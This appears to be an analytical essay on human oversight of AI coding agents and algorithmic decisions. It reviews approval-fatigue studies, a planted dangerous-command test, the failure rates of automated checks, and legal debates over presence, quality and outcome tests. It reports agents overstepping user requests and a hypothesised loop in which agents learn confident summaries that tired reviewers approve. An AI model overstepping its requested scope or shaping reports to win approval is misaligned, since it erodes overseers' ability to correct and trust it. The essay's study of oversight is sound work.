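Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't necessarily help them oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who saw the usual detailed record of its steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

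### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing the agent's actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers to find out whether those who review code carefully also review agents' actions carefully.

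About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

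Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest actions, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They may simply be more careful people, or inspecting diffs may get them used to asking what a command will change.

The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample of developers, but people don't usually exaggerate how often they approve things without looking. Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

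### Approving 97% of requests

Companies that make agents can observe what users do as well as ask them about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't measure the quality of review. It also excludes prompts that users had chosen not to see. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

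The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are evidently willing to say no to the agent, and a plan gives them something to assess. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different one, so the contrast doesn't prove that people review plans well. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that tools shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

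Anthropic also ran a test with a planted dangerous command, which gives much better evidence about the quality of review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

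Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six that the check missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their employer's database might do better. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the test gives a catch rate but not the sensitivity, *d′*, described in the previous section. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was explaining why Claude Code would stop asking for so many approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans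 have used the automated check by default.

The check did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had actually overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. An attentive user would know whether they had agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

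### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still oversee an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By around 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

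Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. The company argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. They are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic's own model classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as happening because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as happening because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

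In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, whereas most of the developers interviewed in 2025 hardly watched at all. The surveyed developers intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). This may be because risky commands are rarer, or because they are harder to spot in time. An interruption rate doesn't show which explanation is right, and it omits cases where someone should have interrupted but didn't.

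### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Monitoring may depend on abilities that come with experience, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents erodes those abilities. Some steps in their argument have much more evidence than others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence they cite | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| People stop paying attention to repeated prompts | Reports of "approval fatigue" among users of agents | Very little |
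| Relying on AI weakens skill and critical thinking | Studies of people using AI for their own work, including one that found reduced brain connectivity during essay writing | Overseeing an agent has a similar effect |
| Weaker skills lead to worse oversight | Research on older automation, and developers who feel distant from code they didn't write | Long use of agents leaves people less able to intervene |
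| Worse oversight leads to worse agents | No direct measurement | Training on careless approvals rewards agents for work that is easy to approve |

The last step is a possible feedback loop. A tired developer might approve a confident summary faster than one that lists doubts. If the agent's maker counts approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, later agents may write more confident summaries, which tired developers will approve even faster. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

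Anthropic's seeded test, published later, supports the first step. It doesn't show a loss of skill, because people don't forget during one session what a dangerous command looks like. The distinction matters because a break might restore a tired reviewer's attention but wouldn't restore knowledge lost over two years. To test for lasting decline, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and have some of them regularly work without agents.

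To counter lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues propose the practice without AI and the rotation described earlier. They also suggest deliberate pauses at important moments to reduce inattention, when the tool could show users a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An employer could also give reviewers who miss seeded errors a break, other work or retraining.

They also want interfaces that help people understand again what the agent is doing. For instance, the agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together. In the loan database, the developer would see the list of applications the script would delete, and might notice that the parent's two applications have different incomes. A pause before the original one-line prompt would help only if the developer used it to open the script.

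Mitchell and colleagues reply to three alternative views. One is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and that they will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is at least a hint that some people do adapt, but the catch rate in Anthropic's test shows how much they would need to improve.

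Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that people need attention and skill to use such tools, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. The people who missed errors in a detailed record of an agent's steps illustrate this.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining view, which is that oversight will be unnecessary once agents are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway. They also argue that training on users' ratings won't produce such agents if the users are too tired to rate them well, but this argument relies on the unproven feedback loop.

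None of these views fully accounts for Anthropic's result. An imperfect automated check can still spot dangerous commands better than a tired person. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for things that need no human judgment, which would leave people to decide the questions that do, such as whether two applications from one parent are really duplicates.

### Approving, watching or setting limits

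A person can also oversee an agent without being there when it acts. In what Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" oversight, someone sets limits before a system runs and revises them based on what it does. The overseer judges whether the limits are tight enough, instead of whether a particular decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux think this could still work for agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for anyone to review each action. But the overseer can't correct an individual decision.

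| | Approving every step | Watching, with the power to interrupt | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One command or edit, often without its effects | A stream of actions and results | The task, the agent's permissions and its past behaviour |
| When they can act | Before each step | While the agent works | Before a task, and between tasks |
| Errors they can catch | A step that is plainly dangerous or goes beyond the request | A wrong direction that becomes clear over several steps | Any action of a forbidden type, however tired the person is |
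| Errors they tend to miss | Harm hidden in a script or spread over several innocent-looking steps | A single fast step that nobody can undo | Harm the agent can do within the limits |
| The loan database | Saved if the developer opens the script | Saved if the developer notices the faulty rule as the agent writes it | Saved if the agent may not delete live records, though the script is still wrong |

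Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone paying attention when the agent acts, but people may be reluctant to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

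Some participants approved or refused each action, and others had an automated reviewer. The rest set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who decided on every action blocked about 60%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which just postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

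Yan's experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well firm limits work, because participants set so few. It does show that giving people the option to set them isn't enough. An employer could set some limits for everyone, such as barring agents from deleting live customer records, so individuals wouldn't have to choose between "ask" and "never".

The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison, but some of the differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in ordinary language. More than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Claude Code's users see far more prompts, most of them probably for harmless actions.

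Approval might therefore work better if agents asked for it rarely and explained what would happen. Many developers seem to want something like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. An AI model classified those actions, and the rate may differ for other agents, but at 0.8%, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would need about four approvals in a 500-step task. The developer would then have time to open a script, and the prompt for the loan database could show the parent's two applications side by side.

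## Should oversight rules judge the quality of review or the presence of a reviewer?

In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, 910 of the 1,053 testers did not refuse it. All the testers took part in the decision, so all would have satisfied a rule that a person must respond to each request. Most would have failed a rule about the quality of review. Whether they satisfied a rule about outcomes would have depended on how much damage such commands do.

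The three tests also give different verdicts on the loan office.

| | Presence test | Quality test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | Whether an officer confirmed or changed each recommendation | Whether officers could and would correct a wrong recommendation | How many applicants the decisions harmed, and how badly |
| When the inspector can know | As soon as the officer clicks | After testing or observing officers | After enough harm has come to light |
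| An officer confirms a sound rejection unread | Pass | Fail | Counts as a right decision |
| An officer reads every file but makes many sound decisions worse | Pass | Doubtful, because careful reading isn't good judgment | Probably a fail |
| The system decides alone and is rarely wrong | Fail | Fail, because nobody reviews | Probably a pass |

### What a reviewer's presence can guarantee

An inspector can check in a log within minutes whether an officer signed off each letter, and nobody has to agree first on what good judgment looks like. The applicant can also learn from the log which officer signed. If no one had to sign the parent's rejection, the lender could blame the company that built the scoring system, and that company could blame the lender's data.

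Another argument for presence is that someone who is refused a loan or sent to prison may have a claim to be considered by another human being, even if a formula would be right more often. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues against most current oversight rules but accepts the concern behind them, citing research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement.

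But the officer who clicked to confirm the parent's rejection never learned about the parental leave, so the parent got no more consideration than a fully automated refusal would have given them. Being heard requires someone who listens, so the claim to be heard better supports a test of quality than a test of presence. A reviewer who does nothing may even do harm. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites evidence that hearing about a human in the loop raises people's initial trust in an AI system. If that human does nothing, the trust is misplaced, and applicants who trust the system are less likely to object.

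### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. They include laws, official guidance, and US manuals and court rulings on the use of risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that policymakers assume in every case that people can oversee algorithms, and rarely cite evidence for this.

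The evidence Green collected mostly points the other way. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. US judges often overrode risk scores, typically to detain people the tool had recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The police trusted their system too much, so telling them to override it more often might have helped. The judges' overrides made decisions worse, and the same instruction could have worsened them further.

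Green also argues that the rules legitimise bad systems. An agency that doubts a system's accuracy can add a reviewer, adopt the system anyway, and point to the reviewer when critics object. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias, but let judges consult the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because it concluded that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

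Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, while a score that is allowed to has to be good. The contradiction isn't quite as strict as Green suggests, since a score that made no difference to Loomis's sentence could still have changed someone else's. But a judge's freedom to ignore a score doesn't make the score more accurate.

Later experiments have mostly supported Green's doubts about reviewers. However, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, whom Green also mentions, caught many of their tool's errors, so the evidence doesn't rule out effective oversight. But it gives legislators no good reason to assume that a reviewer required by law will be effective.

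### The person nearest the accident

A presence test also makes it easy to blame a reviewer who misses an error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which someone with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense.

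One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident to "human error".

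Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

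Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger when they describe oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. At the loan office, the log records the officer's name beside the parent's rejection but omits the manager who gave that officer four hundred files.

A defender of presence tests could reply that the lender should also have to log who chose the scoring system and who sets the officers' workload. Someone would still have to answer for the decision, which is the main advantage of a presence test. The most junior person would no longer have to answer for everything, but the parent wouldn't get a better decision.

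### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

A quality test needs an account of what a reviewer must have. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They propose four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores.
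- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is too dull for anyone to stay attentive, may lack it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

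(Baum and Langer are among the authors, so this account and their later ones don't support each other independently.)

Interactivity covers some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | How the loan officer could lack it | What a better exchange could do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Managers reverse every override | Give the officer a way to correct the income figure, but not make managers accept the correction |
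| Epistemic access | The officer never sees the new payslips | Show the payslips and let the officer compare them with the score |
| Self-control | The officer is too tired to concentrate | Let the officer set the pace, but not shorten the queue |
| Fitting intentions | The officer only wants to clear the files, or is prejudiced against some applicants | Very little |

Interactivity is therefore only one part of the quality of review. A prejudiced officer could skillfully use the evidence screen to find pretexts for rejecting people, and the exchange would still look excellent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating work can make good intentions more likely, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop a reviewer with bad ones.

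Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14 of the AI Act. The exception is fitting intentions, which have little direct equivalent there because the law regulates what people do. They also point out that the Act's list of abilities overseers must have includes interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input. This omission matters in the parent's case, where the output, "reject", was clear but the income figure used to produce it was wrong.

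On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. An officer who couldn't have known about the payslips isn't responsible for missing them, so a quality test could protect reviewers from the misplaced blame that Elish describes. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one.

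Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge of the situation. Read literally, this definition excuses an officer who could have opened the file with one click and didn't bother. It would make more sense to ask whether officers had a fair chance to learn the facts, which depends on how much time they had for each file.

### Does better review work, and can a rule define it?

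Green also doubts rules that require "meaningful" review. The surveyed policies suggest that a reviewer should have the authority to override the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system. Green argues that reviewers often have this authority already and use it badly. Explanations meant to help them understand a system can make them trust its mistakes, and automation bias persists even after training.

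This is a serious objection to any rule that requires things meant to produce good review, such as training and explanations, without checking whether they do. It is a weaker objection to a rule that requires testing how well officers review. If officers catch most planted errors and leave sound recommendations alone, it doesn't matter whether explanations work in general. An office whose officers fail the test can't defend itself by pointing to their training.

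Critics also say quality is too vague for a law. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, complain that the AI Act leaves many of its terms underspecified, partly because researchers are still developing theories of how people and AI interact. An inspector can't easily observe whether overseers are aware of automation bias, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it would be to enforce the Act's requirement that they be able to stay aware of it.

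Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their definition as "an essential feature". A factory worker beside a robot may need a stop button, whereas someone checking university applications may only need to be able to disregard a ranking. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That is reasonable in a philosophical account, but a lender that could be fined needs to know in advance how effective its oversight must be.

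The law could keep a general standard and require each organisation to set specific targets. Before using the scoring system, the lender could state what share of planted errors its officers should catch, including errors of omission like the missing payslips, and how many false overrides it would accept. A regulator could then dispute the targets as too lenient, or show that the office had missed them.

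In its draft impact assessment, the ICO itself considered a more precise option, which was to describe different stages of automation and state which involve people meaningfully. It rated this option green on four of five criteria but red on whether it could be delivered. A main reason it gave for the difficulty was that the option also included a large review of technical and organisational measures, so the red rating isn't strong evidence that precision is impractical.

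### What good review costs

The ICO's assessment quantifies very little of the cost of good review. The ICO estimates that each organisation would spend £111 on reading the new guidance, or about £4.9 million in total across the roughly 44,000 UK businesses it believes use automated decision-making. It also lists £4.7 million a year in saved legal fees among the benefits, but a footnote attributes savings of that size to the new law, not the guidance.

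The assessment gives no figure for reviewers' time because the ICO counts only the costs that its guidance adds, and it attributes most of the cost of compliance to the law. But for an organisation choosing between real review and open automation, reviewers' time is probably the largest cost. At an assumed £20 an hour, spending five minutes on each of 400 loan files would cost about £670 a day, six times the ICO's one-off figure.

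Review doesn't have to cost the same for every decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends automating an AI agent's low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in front of them, and having someone verify high-risk ones independently. A lender could do the same and spend most of its officers' time on large loans and doubtful applications. This saves money only if the risk rating is sound, and the parent's application might have been rated low-risk because it looked like an easy rejection.

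### Gaming, surveillance and blame

An office that knew which errors an inspector would plant could train its officers to catch only those. Outsiders could make this harder by choosing the test cases and changing them often. Offices could still game the test to some extent, but a rule that only requires a reviewer to be present is far easier to game, because an office can comply without reviewing anything.

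Monitoring reviewers may also make their reviews worse. To find out whether officers read the files, an employer may record which documents they open and for how long, and test them with false recommendations. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable can make overseers more attentive but also more stressed. Officers who have to file a report after each override may let an error pass because they doubt they could justify changing it.

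A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring the office instead of the individual. Suppose ten officers each receive ten planted errors and together catch 80 of the 100. The margin of error would be about ±8 percentage points for the whole office, but about ±25 points for one officer with ten cases, which is too wide to justify a reprimand or a bonus. A manager could still tell from the pooled results that the office misses too many errors. Pooling could hide one very careless officer, but the office could check for that separately if it had reason to.

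A quality test could also create a new crumple zone. After a scandal, a lender might announce that its officers had failed the test and send them for training, but still give each of them four hundred files a day. The four conditions make that excuse harder to defend, because the employer controls most of what they require. It decides who may override the AI, what information is in the file, how long shifts last and what earns a promotion. It can also create conflicts of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, and who may neglect fairness when the two seem to conflict.

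Green wouldn't give operators complete immunity, but would judge them by whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job. On that view, the organisation has the duty to ensure good review, but an officer who had time, evidence and authority and still never opened a file would bear some responsibility.

### When automation beats good review

Applicants might reasonably care more about getting the right decision than about how carefully someone reviewed it. An outcome test applies Gaube and colleagues' standard, reducing harm, to people and AI together. If conscientious officers add more errors to an accurate system's decisions than they correct, the test would let the lender drop their review and spend the money on better data or a quick appeal. The test would also have allowed the Swedish screening trial to replace two radiologists with one for most mammograms.

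Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether people should have final control. Laux describes how Airbus let flight software overrule pilots to prevent human error, while Boeing let pilots overrule the software. During the drafting of the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase risks or harm its performance. The version Parliament approved in 2024 doesn't include this restriction.

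Outcome tests work best where everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Laux considers deaths and injuries an uncontroversial measure, but doubts that anyone can measure as neatly whether overseers protect fundamental rights. People would first have to agree on what a fair decision is. An official figure for fairness could give a false impression of certainty.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from parents returning from leave. One scoring system is right for 98% of the other applicants but only half of the parents. Another is right for 97% of everyone.

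| | Right for 98% of others, 50% of parents | Right for 97% of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on other applicants | 198 | 297 |
| Wrong decisions on parents | 50 | 3 |
| All wrong decisions | 248 | 300 |

A test that counted only the total would favour the system that gets half of the parents' applications wrong. The lender could publish results for each group, but it would first have to know which groups to check. Nobody would think to count parents returning from leave until someone noticed the problem, and the person most likely to notice it is an officer reading a file.

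Some harms don't come from errors. Green points out that critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which would continue, and perhaps spread, if the software became more accurate. An outcome test that counted only wrong matches would miss that harm. Outcomes also take time to observe, and by the time a lender has a year of results, the parent may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

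### Making the institution prove its case

Green's own proposal would require an agency to justify in writing any use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before that use begins. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable at any level of accuracy, as many critics think police facial recognition is. If not, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning whether it is open to inspection and has done well in rigorous tests for that task.

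Green would let the algorithm decide mostly alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. Only people would decide if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

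Green's proposal would also require evidence for any human oversight. The agency or developer would test how people use the algorithm, starting with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and can reveal where people and the algorithm work poorly together. It would then test the staff who will do the work, and keep monitoring them once the system is in use. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. As a model for cities, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

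One objection is that this could keep poor human decisions in place while an agency gathers evidence. Green answers that an agency can improve decisions without buying an algorithm. That is true, but it doesn't help applicants if the agency does nothing. The proposal is also designed for government, and a private lender has no council to answer to. But a lender could easily adopt the requirement to test oversight before relying on it, which is the part the loan office most obviously lacks.

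Laux supports asking for evidence but worries that, after approval, overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all guard against people in office abusing their position. Laux would also build AI oversight on distrust, using six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

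Periodical mandates would mean rotating the outside auditors, so that they don't go easy on a company to win its next contract. But an auditor who moves on every few years has less time to learn how a system works. Limited competence means restricting each institution's powers and having other institutions check it. Justiciability means that people can take a bad decision to court or appeal against it.

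Collective decisions guard against one corrupt or careless reviewer and can also improve judgment. If three officers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Laux questions why the AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, because two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments. But officers who all use the same score, without knowing that it ignores parental leave, won't make independent mistakes. Groups can also amplify their members' errors.

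Acting on distrust through rotation, appeals and panels also takes money and time, and Laux presents the principles as a general framework without testing them. They are still a useful complement to Green's proposal, because an agency that has to prove its own oversight works has an obvious interest in finding that it does.

### Can one rule use all three tests?

One rule could combine the three tests. It would require a person to be present as a minimum, oblige the organisation to design for good review, and use outcomes to judge whether the arrangement worked.

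If the minimum requirement were a click on every decision, it would bring back the empty approvals that Green criticises and prohibit automation that serves people well. It would make more sense to require a named person who can stop the system, and someone applicants can contact who can change the decision. The organisation would have to have a person review individual cases wherever the law or the stakes require it, or wherever it tells people that a human decides.

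Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the loan office, the officers would do the first, the analyst would do the second, and a compliance officer would check that both had the means to do their jobs.

The combination is only useful if the rule also settles what happens when the tests disagree.

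| What an inspector finds | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Officers confirm files unread, but the system is rarely wrong | The lender provides real review, or openly automates if the law allows it |
| Officers miss planted errors because they have a minute per file | The lender has failed in its duty, and the officers aren't to blame |
| Officers catch most planted errors, but many applicants still suffer harm | The lender repairs the system or stops using it |
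| Results are good overall but bad for parents returning from leave | The lender reopens those cases and corrects the scoring |
| The system decides alone, the lender says so, and errors are few and mild | The lender may continue, as long as it checks results by group and applicants can reach someone |

The first row is the most debatable, since officers who clicked through without reviewing may have harmed nobody. But the pretence of review discourages applicants from objecting, and the lender doesn't know whether its officers would notice if the system got worse. Good results therefore shouldn't excuse a false claim of review. It would also be wrong to excuse a harmful system because the officers using it are careful, which is the mistake Green sees in the Wisconsin ruling.

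The combined rule would cost more than any single test, and a small lender might struggle to run seeded trials and compare results across groups. Lenders that use the same scoring system could share the work, or the system's provider could do much of it before selling the product. Each lender would still have to check its own officers, because a provider's trial with rested volunteers wouldn't show how well an officer reviews the four hundredth file of the day.
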